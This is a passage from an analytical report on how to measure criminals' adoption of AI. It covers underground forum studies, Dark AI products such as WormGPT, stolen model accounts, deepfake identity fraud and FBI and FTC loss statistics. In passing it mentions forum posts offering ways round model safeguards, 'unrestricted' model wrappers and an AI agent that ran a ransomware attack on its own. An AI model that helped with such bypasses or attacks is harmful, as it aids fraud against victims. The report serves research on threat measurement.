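| Forums | A wide range, open to anyone | 21, including vetted ones | Nine communities on one forum |
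| Way of finding AI talk | 13 broad terms | A question to an AI search tool | 32 narrow expressions |
| Material found | 175,290 threads | 12,707 threads | 1,102 posts and comments |
| Close reading | 3,203 threads, then 575 | 163 threads | Samples only |

Hughes et al. and Dupont et al. largely agree. In both samples, criminals preferred mainstream AI to products made for crime, had more success using AI for fraud than for hacking, and doubted many of the claims they heard. ReliaQuest, a security company, also sees forum members turning from dedicated criminal models to mainstream and open-weight ones. The agreement carries some weight because the two academic teams used different archives and largely different kinds of forum. If only amateurs on open forums had struggled with AI, members of vetted forums should have shown better results.

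The studies disagree more about how far adoption had got. The study by Dupont and colleagues covers the period up to July 2025, half a year before the mass use of Claude began, so "experimental curiosity" describes a period that has ended. Their exclusions may also have made adoption look less advanced than it was. Hughes and colleagues kept sexual content in their sample and found clear signs of use there, including a service that sold fake nude pictures of real women as early as 2023.

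Security companies give a more mixed picture. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* finds that about 1% of the posts it analysed are about using AI during an attack, and that some malware sellers now advertise their code as written by humans. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon believes AI crime tools are surging on the dark web, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*. Both can be true if the trade is small but growing fast.

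Sundriyal and colleagues disagree more directly with the idea that forums give no advance notice. They found that 62% of all AI talk on Dread took place in its hacking community. AI terms appeared in about 1% of that community's posts and comments, roughly six times the share in any other part of the forum. They therefore recommend watching the hackers for early warning of what the other criminals will do. They make a preliminary estimate of the warning time from the delays of 18 and 27 months before the bank-fraud and money-laundering communities first mentioned AI.

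This would show one group of criminals adopting AI before another, which is compatible with criminals as a whole adopting it at the same time as everyone else. It also rests on very little data, since the bank-fraud community mentioned AI three times and the launderers five times. If the three mentions had fallen at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, the first would have come in the 18th month or later about 15% of the time. Chance would almost never delay the first of five mentions by 27 months, but all five were comments, not new posts, and several could come from the same conversation. The delays are worth testing on a larger forum, but there is too little evidence to use 18 or 27 months in a forecast yet.

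### Why talk can fall while use grows

Hughes and colleagues found that threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. After reading the threads, they suggest that discussion fell because AI writing had become an ordinary part of the job, not because people had lost interest. Members compared methods and reported results at first, but had less to ask as the methods began to work well.

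Forum posts about a technology could fall while its use keeps rising. In the simple model of the S-shaped curve, new adoption is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted. Suppose that each new user posts a few questions while learning and then stops posting. The number of posts will then depend on the number of new users, not the total, so it will peak when half the eventual users have adopted and fall from then on. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 both when *p* is 10% and when it is 90%, so a forum would have the same number of posts at both points, with nine times as many people using the technology at the second.

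Discussion of Dark AI products has also declined, in this case since early 2024, but the researchers interpret this decline as a sign of disappointment. Members had complained that the products were of little use and moved on to mainstream models. Monthly post counts would fall in both cases, so it takes reading the threads to learn that Dark AI products had mostly failed while the other technology had probably succeeded.

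Even for article writing, success is only one possible explanation. Members who ran websites were earning less from 2024 onwards, so some may have given up the business. Forums have also been losing visitors, and conversations may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Measuring AI threads as a share of all threads would correct for a shrinking forum, but it would not distinguish people who had mastered AI writing from people who had left the business.

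Counts can also rise for misleading reasons. Some members have chatbots write long, bland posts to build their reputations, which adds text without adding users. A few people write much of what appears (on Dread, 8.8% of accounts produced 48.4% of all posts and comments), so a handful of enthusiasts could noticeably raise the total. Counting the different accounts that mention AI would reduce this problem.

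These problems make a simple rule such as "raise the forecast when AI posts double" unreliable. It would raise the forecast sharply during the first excitement about a new tool, then lower it as the tool became routine. An observer would do better to record what members post about as well as how often. Requests for access suggest curiosity, while complaints about maintaining a program or finding buyers for it come from people who have already built something. By that standard, the 2026 complaints about technical debt are stronger evidence of adoption than the number of threads naming Claude.

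The number of comments on posts about AI may also help measure adoption. Sundriyal and colleagues found that in the Dread communities for stolen card data, where AI was a rare subject, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, AI posts drew no more comments than other posts. The researchers think AI was still a novelty to the card thieves but routine for the hackers. If so, a shrinking gap in comments could show that a technology is becoming routine even when the number of posts about it stays flat. However, the comparison includes only 29 AI posts from the card communities, and hackers may also comment less on a subject because it bores them.

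Records of what criminals type into AI systems capture use by people who may never mention AI on a forum. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers, which were running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. These logs cover only attackers whose machines Talos managed to observe.

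## Measuring adoption from offers, prices and identity fraud

Few researchers see logs from criminals' computers, but outsiders can look for traces of sales and identity fraud. Sellers have to publish offers and prices, and often take payment in cryptocurrencies whose transactions are public. A forged identity leaves a trace when someone presents it to a bank. These traces are usually better evidence of real use than forum conversations, though adverts are only slightly better.

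### What an advert, a price and a surviving seller reveal

The number of adverts can hold steady while the services behind them stop working, because an advert costs little to post and nothing to leave up. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied AI services that sellers offered to criminals in 2023, and obtained nine of them. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked, but 24 of the 25 adverts the researchers had found were still online.

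How believable an advert is depends partly on the seller's history. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum member called Snow, who in March 2026 announced a marketplace for stolen company data that uses machine learning to sort the files. Snow had been posting for more than four years and had over 600 positive reactions, a reputation that a false claim would put at risk. Two sellers of access to mainstream AI models, by contrast, were new to the forums. Other members quickly endorsed them, but a seller can write endorsements from a second account.

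Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more offers to hire or work with people who can apply AI for others. Some come from members who regularly recruit programmers and con artists. An employer has less reason than a seller to exaggerate how useful AI is, so I would give a rise in job adverts more weight than an equal rise in product adverts.

A price is informative mainly when somebody pays it. If the price of a tool falls by half, sellers may have found a cheaper way to make it, or buyers may have lost interest. Sales would probably rise in the first case and fall in the second, so an observer who sees only the price can't tell which happened. A high price that people do pay is more useful, because it sets a rough minimum on what they expect to gain. Somebody might spend $8 on a chatbot out of curiosity, but somebody who spends $3,000 on a year of deepfake software presumably plans to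 earn it back.

A seller who stays in business for a year has probably found some paying customers, but sellers can disappear for reasons other than weak demand. Of the five products in Lin and colleagues' sample that had stopped working, three had failed because they ran on old OpenAI models that the company retired in January 2024.

Repeat sales avoid most of these problems but are the hardest to observe. No published statistics on criminal AI services measure them directly, and the best substitutes are payment records and leaked customer data.

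### WormGPT, FraudGPT and the trade in Dark AI

The first advert for a Dark AI product that Lin and colleagues found dates from April 2023. That July and August, the number rose from two to 12, including the two that became famous, WormGPT at €109 a month and FraudGPT at €90. Their sellers claimed that both could write malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites.

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. According to all three websites, buyers would be emailed access automatically once their payment arrived, but the researchers received no such email for any of them. Other customers complained of the same thing on forums. When the researchers asked how well DarkBERT worked, its seller grew suspicious and refused to sell it to them.

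The study is best known for counting 212 malicious AI services, but only 14 of these were commercial. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anybody can set up a customised chatbot. The researchers counted a chatbot if it produced usable malicious code, a phishing email or a scam page in at least one of three attempts at a request. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. However, unrestricted chatbots also attract people who want rude jokes or erotic stories, so not all of these uses were criminal.

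The commercial trade in malicious services built on large language models was tiny. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Eleven sellers had posted the 25 listings (0.2%) that advertised such a service.

The researchers also traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The study reports that these received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, totalling 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, and values them at $28,325. That value looks too high. At that summer's prices, which stayed below $31,000 for bitcoin and $2,000 for ether, the payments were worth about $10,000 to $12,000. The study's dollar amounts, $26,783 for the bitcoin and $1,542 for the ether, are close to the price of one whole coin of each in October 2023, so the study may have used those prices without multiplying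 them by the number of coins received. The lower total also fits the advertised price better, at between $120 and $140 a payment.

The number of payments matters more here than the dollar amount. The most notorious Dark AI product received 84 payments in nearly eight weeks at the addresses the researchers could find, and some of the people who paid never got access. Anyone reading the press coverage at the time would have expected a far larger business.

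WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, finds that "WormGPT" has become a generic label for unrestricted AI. The current versions share no code with the original, and many are simple interfaces to commercial or open-weight models such as Grok and Mixtral. FraudGPT has also switched to reselling lawful models. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived rebrandings and warns that a new name may only mean that a seller is trying to escape the reputation of the last one.

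A count of brands is almost useless as a measure of growth because one seller can use several names. The 27 products that Dupont and colleagues found in 50 threads from January to July 2025 could be 27 independent businesses, or a handful of people with several names each. The count would also rise if a cheated customer's complaint forced a swindler to start again under a new brand.

Measures of how much people discuss these products also conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* reports that the security company Kela counted 219% more mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics in 2024, yet the Cambridge data show discussion of Dark AI declining from early that year. Part of the gap may arise because WormGPT and FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, so comparing whole years sets twelve months of discussion against about six. With a flat monthly number,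 that would explain a doubling at most, and Kela's figure is more than a tripling. Kela also monitors other forums and counts tactics as well as products.

Hughes and colleagues add that new Dark AI products appeared on most of the major forums until late 2024, and that members posted many requests for free access. Such requests show interest, but not willingness to pay €109 a month.

### What a leaked customer list showed

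The most direct evidence on sales comes from a leak. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the source code of one "hacker AI". More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200, roughly 5%, had paid.

The service ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. It answered questions by summarising public articles on cybersecurity. Two of the advertised functions, automatically searching for ways into a network and generating viruses that change their own code, did not exist. An analyst who used the listing to date the spread of AI malware generation would have been wrong, because the criminals who bought the service did not get that capability.

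The 5% figure comes from one service, which may be worse than most. Some products in the 2023 study did work, including DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, which wrote functioning malicious code that virus scanners missed. A forecaster could still treat the 5% as a reason to be wary of the registration and download counts that sellers like to quote.

The range of prices has widened since 2023, when most of the monthly subscriptions in Lin and colleagues' sample cost between $65 and $199. According to Kommersant, sellers now ask $60 to $700 for general-purpose models passed off as special ones. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) describes an $8 subscription, and Rapid7 finds that professional systems can cost thousands of dollars.

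I think the $8 subscription mainly shows how little criminal AI products cost to make, not that they have become mass products. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so a seller who adds only a new name and a chat window can't charge much to buyers who know this. Sellers charging $700 are either offering something more or finding buyers who don't know, and nobody can tell which from the price.

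### Stolen and resold accounts

The trade in stolen ChatGPT and Claude accounts should be better evidence that criminals want capable models than sales of hacker AIs are. Buyers can tell whether a stolen account works when they log in, but they may take some time to recognise a fake hacker AI. Sophos found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Rapid7 describes free tools and stolen access as the usual choice at the cheap end of the market, ahead of paid Dark AI.

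The NCSC also pointed to illegal resellers of model access when it explained the attacks in autumn 2026. A warning system that tracked only products with names like WormGPT would have missed these resellers.

The number of AI accounts on sale depends partly on how many lawful users there are to steal from. Criminals often steal passwords in bulk, using malicious software that copies everything saved in a victim's browser. As more office workers open AI accounts, more of those accounts are stolen, whether or not any criminal wants them. A count of listings could therefore lag ordinary adoption by a few months, which would make it unsuitable as an early warning.

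Not all buyers of stolen accounts are otherwise criminals. Some want a cheap subscription, and others live in countries such as Russia and China, where the main American companies don't offer their services. Recording the price of a stolen account alongside that of a lawful one would help show why people buy them. Suppose that a lawful account costs $20 a month and a stolen one $5. Buyers are getting a discount for the risk that the account stops working. If the price of the stolen account rose to $40, buyers would be paying extra for anonymity or for access they couldn't get lawfully, which would be much more worrying.

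Developers can see more of this trade than outside researchers. Requests made with a stolen key still run on the developer's computers, so the company can examine what the thief did with the key and when the use began. The developer has no such record when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Suppliers to scam centres

Scam centres are compounds, many of them in South-East Asia, where large numbers of workers, often victims of trafficking, run romance and investment scams. These centres buy in bulk, so their purchases may be better evidence of how deepfakes are spreading than the activity of hobbyists on a forum.

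Elliptic's total for payments through Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace, doesn't separate AI from everything else on sale. To isolate AI sales, investigators would have to find the cryptocurrency addresses of individual deepfake sellers and add up the payments to them, as Lin and colleagues did for WormGPT. This works well for a shop that takes payment directly, but less well where the marketplace holds the money in escrow, since payments for a face-swapping program and for a batch of SIM cards may then pass through the same address. A sum of payments also leaves out copies that criminals pirate from each other.

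TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, reports in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) that a vendor called NiMingZhe charged about $500 for a model of one face and about $3,000 for a year's deepfake package. Sophos saw adverts for voice bots for fraudulent phone calls, and for a service that creates invented women, complete with pictures and messages, for romance fraud. Help Net Security mentions AI calling systems that deal with victims automatically, and sellers who offer to run language models for clients who lack the equipment.

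A scam centre that takes tens of thousands of dollars from a single victim can afford $3,000 a year for software even if it helps only occasionally, so a sale doesn't show that the software has changed the business much. TRM says that scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce, and it treats AI replacing those workers as a future possibility. If AI were already replacing many of them, compounds would probably need fewer people for the same takings, and staff numbers might then be a better measure of adoption than software sales.

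### Attacks on identity checks

Much of the deepfake trade targets the identity checks that banks and other platforms run on customers. The customer usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or short video, so that the company can compare the faces and confirm that a living person is present.

Fraudsters can attack identity checks by forging a document, with AI or ordinary photo-editing software. They can also invent a person, known as a synthetic identity, who may combine somebody's real identity number with a false name and face. Or they can use a deepfake to imitate the owner of a genuine stolen document. Rapid7 found sellers offering the tools for all of these methods, as well as complete packages for opening an account. TRM describes Novin Verify, a service with links to Iran that sells sets of AI-made passports and proofs of address. Accounts opened this way are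 useful for receiving and moving stolen money, so launderers who hardly mention AI on forums may still be customers.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued an alert about deepfakes in 2024. According to TRM, the alert included a service that makes false documents and defeats selfie checks. Because the alert was based on reports from banks, it is good evidence that the method was in use by then, but it doesn't give the share of new accounts that criminals opened this way.

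Companies that check identities can measure that share better because they see failed attempts as well as successful ones. A failed attempt causes no loss or complaint, so it never appears in the FBI's figures. But it does show that somebody had the tool and tried it, which is what a measure of adoption should capture. The attempt rate could also change months before losses do.

But such a rate usually counts what detection software flags, and deepfakes are rare enough for false alarms to outnumber the real detections. Suppose a company runs a million checks, of which 1,000 involve a deepfake, and its software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 500 genuine customers. It will flag 900 deepfakes and about 2,000 genuine customers, so only about 31% of the reported "deepfake attempts" will be deepfakes. If the company then makes its software more sensitive, the reported rate will rise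 even though fraudsters have changed nothing.

One fraudster may also try the same deepfaked face 50 times. A company will record this as 50 deepfakes if it counts attempts, but only one if it counts people.

Confirming that AI made a particular image is even harder. A well-forged passport photo looks much the same whether the forger used an image generator or careful editing, and the customer who submitted it disappears after the check fails. Proof usually requires a seized computer, a confession or an inside source. The best-known cases involve North Koreans who use AI-built identities and deepfake video interviews to get remote jobs at companies they later rob. Even in these cases, TRM says, reliable attribution depends on a handful of US prosecutions, sanctions decisions and United Nations findings.

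Rapid7 and TRM support their accounts of attacks on identity checks with adverts, prices and cases. Neither gives the share of attempts that investigators have confirmed as AI-made, without which it is impossible to tell whether deepfakes are behind one failed check in ten or one in a thousand. TechRadar's *'Weaponized AI' could be the biggest security threat facing your business* cites more than $347 million in verified losses from deepfake identity attacks, but a few very large thefts could account for most of that total.

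### The claim that a third of forum offers are AI services

*Теневой профит* (Bely, 2026), a November 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, put ready-made AI services at 34% of offers on underground hacking forums. Taken literally, this means about a third of everything for sale on those forums is an AI service.

The figure comes from RED Security, a Russian security company that belongs to the telecoms group MTS. CNews' *Red Security* (2026), published the same day, uses a different denominator. It reports that, of the posts about attacks and fraud *with AI*, 34% offer a finished service. The rest contain other things, such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. The figure therefore does not measure AI's share of the whole market.

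RED Security's other figures make the literal reading very hard to believe. In September, 52% of commercial adverts offered "grey" services such as fake reviews and manipulated search results, according to Kommersant's *Доля предложений нелегальных ИТ-услуг за год увеличилась с 44% до 52%* (2026). In July, 47% of dark-web adverts sold leaked databases, according to CNews' *RED Security SOC* (2026). Together with the 34%, these figures add up to 133%. The obvious explanation is that they are shares of different totals, though a few adverts might belong to two categories.

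| Share | What the adverts or posts offer | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | AI services for crime | 13,353 listings on nine markets and forums, 2022–23 | Lin and colleagues |
| 34% | Ready-made AI services | Posts about attacks and fraud with AI, 2026 | RED Security |
| 52% | "Grey" services | Commercial adverts on underground forums, September 2026 | RED Security |
| 47% | Leaked databases | Dark-web adverts, July 2026 | RED Security |

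RED Security's growth figures are also hard to reconcile. On 24 November, the company announced that adverts for ready-made AI services had tripled in a year. Three days later, CNews' *RED Security* (2026) reported that adverts for AI tools of all kinds had risen about fivefold, based on more than 700,000 forum adverts from October 2025 to October 2026. If there were 1,000 AI adverts a year ago, there would be about 5,000 now. If 34% of those are for ready-made services, that is 1,700, and a threefold rise implies about 570 a year earlier. The share of ready-made services would then have fallen from 57% to 34%, yet the company describes a shift towards them. The two announcements presumably count different things, or one of them is wrong.

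Tretyak's press article *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (2026) reports that "demand" for AI tools has risen fivefold, although RED Security counted sellers' adverts. More usefully, it reports that deepfakes make up 25% of the adverts and that criminals use them mostly to forge documents and pass identity checks. This fits what Rapid7 and TRM found elsewhere.

I accept on this evidence that Russian-speaking sellers posted many more AI adverts in 2026 than in 2025. But I wouldn't use the 34%, the threefold rise or the fivefold rise in a forecast until another team had repeated the count on the same forums with published search terms. The academic archives make that feasible for the forums they cover.

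### The TRM Labs index

TRM's index of AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. These scores are not percentages.

TRM scores four types of crime: scams, hacking, ransomware and the drug trade. Each gets up to 100 points on three components. Prevalence is the share of known activity with some connection to AI. Breadth is the number of stages, from choosing targets to cashing out, at which criminals use AI. Sophistication is how advanced the use is, with fully autonomous systems at the top. TRM then combines the components into a weighted score. Where it can't measure AI use directly, it relies on expert judgment.

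Only prevalence measures how widely criminals have adopted AI. A single gang can raise breadth by using AI at a new stage, or sophistication by using it in a more advanced way. Suppose the three components have equal weight and prevalence is 10 points in both years. If breadth rises from 40 to 80 and sophistication from 34 to 72, the index rises from 28 to 54, as TRM's did, even though the share of crime that involves AI hasn't changed. TRM doesn't say this happened, and it probably didn't, but the overall score can't rule it out.

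In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, an attack in which an AI agent carried out the technical work of a ransomware operation by itself. The attackers gave the victim no reliable way to pay. The attack demonstrated an important capability and belongs near the top of any scale of sophistication, but in a measure of adoption it counts only as one failed business.

TRM introduced the index in August 2026 and scored 2024 retrospectively from evidence dated to that year. Using dated evidence is a sensible precaution against hindsight, but nobody in 2024 could have used the score of 28 in a forecast. The method also makes the index depend on what people published. Reporters and security companies wrote far more about criminal AI in 2026 than in 2024, which gave the experts more stages and more advanced uses to find.

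TRM rates scams as the only "mature" type of crime, with AI in use across nearly the whole operation. But in the spring of 2026, Sophos found only a limited number of criminals on underground forums using generative AI for deception. The two companies watch different people, and large scam centres have little reason to discuss their work on forums. Both companies could therefore be right about the people they watch, but they can't both be right about fraudsters in general.

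TRM's count of reports in which AI was part of the scam is more informative than its index. References to AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but some victims mentioned AI only because they had asked a chatbot whether they were being cheated. TRM separated those out and found that reports in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold. That count still leaves out victims who never noticed the AI, and a 13-fold rise means little without knowing what share of reports involved AI at the start. If TRM published that share for each year, along with its prevalence scores, other researchers could compare them with their own counts of adverts and payments.

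## Reading fraud-loss statistics

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), of which 22,364 (2.2%) refer to AI. Those complaints account for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in total losses. To interpret these percentages, we need to know how a complaint gets into each total.

### From a victim to a published total

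A retired teacher might see a video of a famous investor recommending a trading website and send the site $40,000 over three months. Several things have to happen before her loss appears in the FBI's figures on AI-related fraud.

The teacher first has to notice the theft. Fake trading sites show invented profits, so she may not find out until she tries to withdraw money. Then she has to tell the authorities, which most victims never do. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. An older Justice Department estimate puts reporting to law enforcement at 15%. If she tells only her bank, IC3 may never hear of the loss.

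IC3's complaint form has no question about the type of scam. According to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, victims describe the crime in their own words, and FBI analysts then work out its type and the actual loss. Each complaint gets only one type, so an analyst may have to choose between romance and investment fraud when a fake investment begins on a dating app.

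The "AI Related" label is separate from the crime type and applies to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A teacher who loses $40,000 to an investment scam promoted in a video adds to the AI total if she writes that the video must have been a deepfake made with AI. If she writes only that she saw an advert, her loss goes into the investment total but not the AI total.

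Loss statistics omit some harm even when the victim reports everything. The FBI's figures for ransomware losses don't normally include lost business, wages or files, or the cost of repairs, and some companies report no loss at all. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of only $32 million. Sixteen of the complaints mentioned AI, and their combined recorded loss was zero. Readers could therefore learn very little about AI-assisted hacking from these figures, even if every victim recognised that AI was involved.

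Publication is the last step. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), by the television station KTVU, covered the new FBI report on 7 April 2026, three to 15 months after the losses occurred.

### Why AI-related complaints have larger losses

The mean loss per complaint is about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from the kinds of fraud involved, so it does not show that AI makes fraud nearly twice as profitable.

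Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. They are expensive with or without AI, with a mean loss of $118,500, while the mean for everything else is $13,100. They also make up 19.5% of AI-related complaints, compared with 7.2% of all complaints. If every AI-related complaint had involved only the ordinary loss for its group, the mean would have been:

0.195 × $118,500 + 0.805 × $13,100 ≈ $33,600

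The larger share of investment scams would by itself raise the mean loss from $20,700 to $33,600, about two-thirds of the gap. The other third comes from larger losses within each group. Losses averaged $145,100 in AI-related investment complaints and $14,500 in other AI-related complaints.

AI may have caused some of that remaining difference, for example by making scams more convincing. But some fraudsters offer AI as the product. The FTC has sued companies for falsely claiming that their AI would make customers money. A victim of a fake "AI trading robot" will naturally mention AI, even if the seller used none.

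Breaking the figures down by crime type makes a general AI effect look less likely.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | Mean loss, AI-related | Mean loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
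| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $1,700 | $1,400 |

In romance and tech-support fraud, the AI-related losses were smaller than usual. Romance fraud consists largely of conversation, so if chatbots greatly increased what a scammer could take from each victim, it would be a likely place to see the effect. (They could still help scammers to reach more victims, which a mean loss wouldn't show.)

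The largest difference is in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. But 135 complaints are few enough that one large theft could raise the average substantially. If a single company had lost $12 million, the other 134 complaints would average $136,000, not far above the ordinary figure.

The breakdown by crime type also omits about 40% of AI-related complaints, compared with 24% of all complaints. The omitted AI-related complaints involve only about $95 million, so they can't change the overall picture much, but they could change the mean for one of the smaller categories.

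These figures don't show a trend, because the FBI didn't record AI-related losses in 2023 or 2024. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses that year were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

A second year of data will give only limited evidence of whether AI fraud is growing, because the share of victims who recognise the AI and mention it in a complaint can also change. If criminals use AI to deceive 100,000 people every year and that share rises from 10% to 20%, the FBI's count will double from 10,000 to 20,000 even though the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

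### Victims who miss AI and victims who imagine it

Victims are most likely to miss AI when it only writes text. The FBI says chatbots can quickly produce emails that sound like a company's chief executive, but a well-written email contains no sign of who or what wrote it. This may be why only 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise mention AI. A cloned voice or a video with badly matched lips gives the victim more to notice, so the count is probably more complete for deepfakes than for text.

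Familiarity with AI may also affect how often complainants mention it. Complainants aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, and those under 18 in 2.7%. However, the two groups suffer different crimes, with far more extortion among the young, so age may not explain the difference.

Fraud complaints can also overstate AI's role. A victim who spoke to a human reading from a script may later decide it was a machine, because being fooled by a sophisticated fake is less embarrassing than believing an ordinary lie. Other complaints mention AI for reasons unrelated to how the scam worked. TRM Labs, for example, set aside reports in which the victims had only asked a chatbot for advice.

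The FBI compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison isn't evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

In the trade press, SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It is a floor only if the losses that victims failed to connect with AI are larger than those they wrongly connected with it. A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let *c* be the share of the AI-related losses in which criminals really used AI, and *m* the share of all other losses in which they used it without the victim saying so. Then:

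Losses involving AI = *c* × $0.893 billion + *m* × $19.984 billion

The values of *c* and *m* below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They are not estimates.

| Case | *c* | *m* | Losses involving AI | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1% | $0.65 billion | 3% |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | $2.6 billion | 13% |
| High | 90% | 30% | $6.8 billion | 33% |

The result varies about tenfold, mainly because of *m*, which applies to losses 22 times larger than the AI-related ones. Even if half of the AI-related losses had nothing to do with criminals' use of AI, $893 million would still be an underestimate if criminals used AI in more than 2.2% of the other losses. That threshold is low, given how many sellers now supply scam centres with AI tools, so SecureWorld is probably right that the figure is too low.

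AI can be involved in a loss without causing it. Many of these scams would have worked with a human writer and a stolen photograph. If AI raised the scammers' takings by a quarter in the middle case, they would have taken about $2.1 billion without it. AI would then be responsible for about $0.5 billion, which is less than the FBI's figure of $893 million. Anyone citing that figure as a minimum has to specify whether they mean losses involving AI or losses caused by it.

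### How a few answers can dominate a loss estimate

Some estimates of fraud come from surveys, which can reach victims who never complained to anyone. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) argues that the surveys of cybercrime losses it examines deserve no trust at all. The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, although the true averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. Most of the discrepancy comes from a few men who claim very high totals.

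Loss surveys have the same weakness, and extrapolating from a sample to a population makes it worse. If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million, they multiply every reported dollar by 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Mistakes don't cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount.

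In an FTC survey of identity theft in 2006, two answers out of almost 5,000 would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion if the agency had not rejected them. One was a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property.

Fraud is also rare enough that a few invented answers can distort survey results, since most honest respondents have nothing to report. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent answers, up to half of the reported victims could be fictitious.

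The FBI's total is less fragile because it is a sum of complaints, not a projection from a sample. A false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total, unless an analyst corrects it. But the total can still depend heavily on a few people. Florêncio and Herley suggest checking this by dividing the mean loss by the median, the loss of the person in the middle. For American household wealth, which is very unequal, the ratio is about 4. An early IC3 report had a mean of $5,580 and a median of $575, a ratio of almost 10.

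Losses look even more concentrated in more recent American data. In 2024, people aged 60 or over who told the FTC they had lost money reported a median loss of $900 and a mean of about $21,900, or 24 times as much. The FBI's headline figures for 2025 include a mean but no median, so readers can't make the same comparison for the AI-related losses it reports.

One small category suggests that losses in AI-related complaints are also uneven. Only 63 AI-related complaints concerned counterfeiting and intellectual property. They made up 2.6% of the complaints in that category but 38% of its losses, most likely because of one or two very large claims. Complaint counts are therefore a safer basis for forecasts than dollar losses. A large loss at one company could double the losses in a small category, while the total number of AI-related complaints would double only if thousands more people mentioned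 AI.

### Adjusting for fraud that nobody reports

Complaint totals are also too low because most victims don't file complaints. In its annual report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) tries to correct for this using a study of nine FTC court cases. The study checked lists of affected customers against the complaints database. On average, 2.0% of customers had complained in cases with mean losses below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher mean losses.

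The FTC then divided the losses reported for 2024 by these rates. Losses under $1,000 totaled $154 million, which divided by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. Larger losses totaled $12.6 billion, which divided by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The FTC's total, from unrounded figures, is $195.9 billion.

Most of that total depends on a reporting rate that nobody has measured. None of the nine cases had a mean loss of $10,000 or more, but losses of that size make up 93% of the money reported to the FTC. Someone who has lost $200,000 is presumably more likely to complain than someone who has lost $1,500. The FTC therefore publishes a second estimate alongside the first. For this one, it assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 complained, which lowers the total to $31.3 billion, less than a sixth of the first estimate.

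Multiplying reported losses to account for unreported fraud shares part of the problem with surveys, because it also magnifies errors. At a reporting rate of 6.7%, each reported dollar becomes about $15, so a mistaken claim of $10 million adds roughly $150 million to the estimate.

The Consumer Federation of America applies a single multiplier to all the FBI's loss figures. Its report *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total for 2025 by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion, which in effect assumes that victims report about 14% of losses. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same number.

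This assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to report as other victims, and that they are right about AI being used. The FBI's $148.2 billion total already includes the $6.3 billion in AI-related losses, although the release says AI "added another $6.3 billion".

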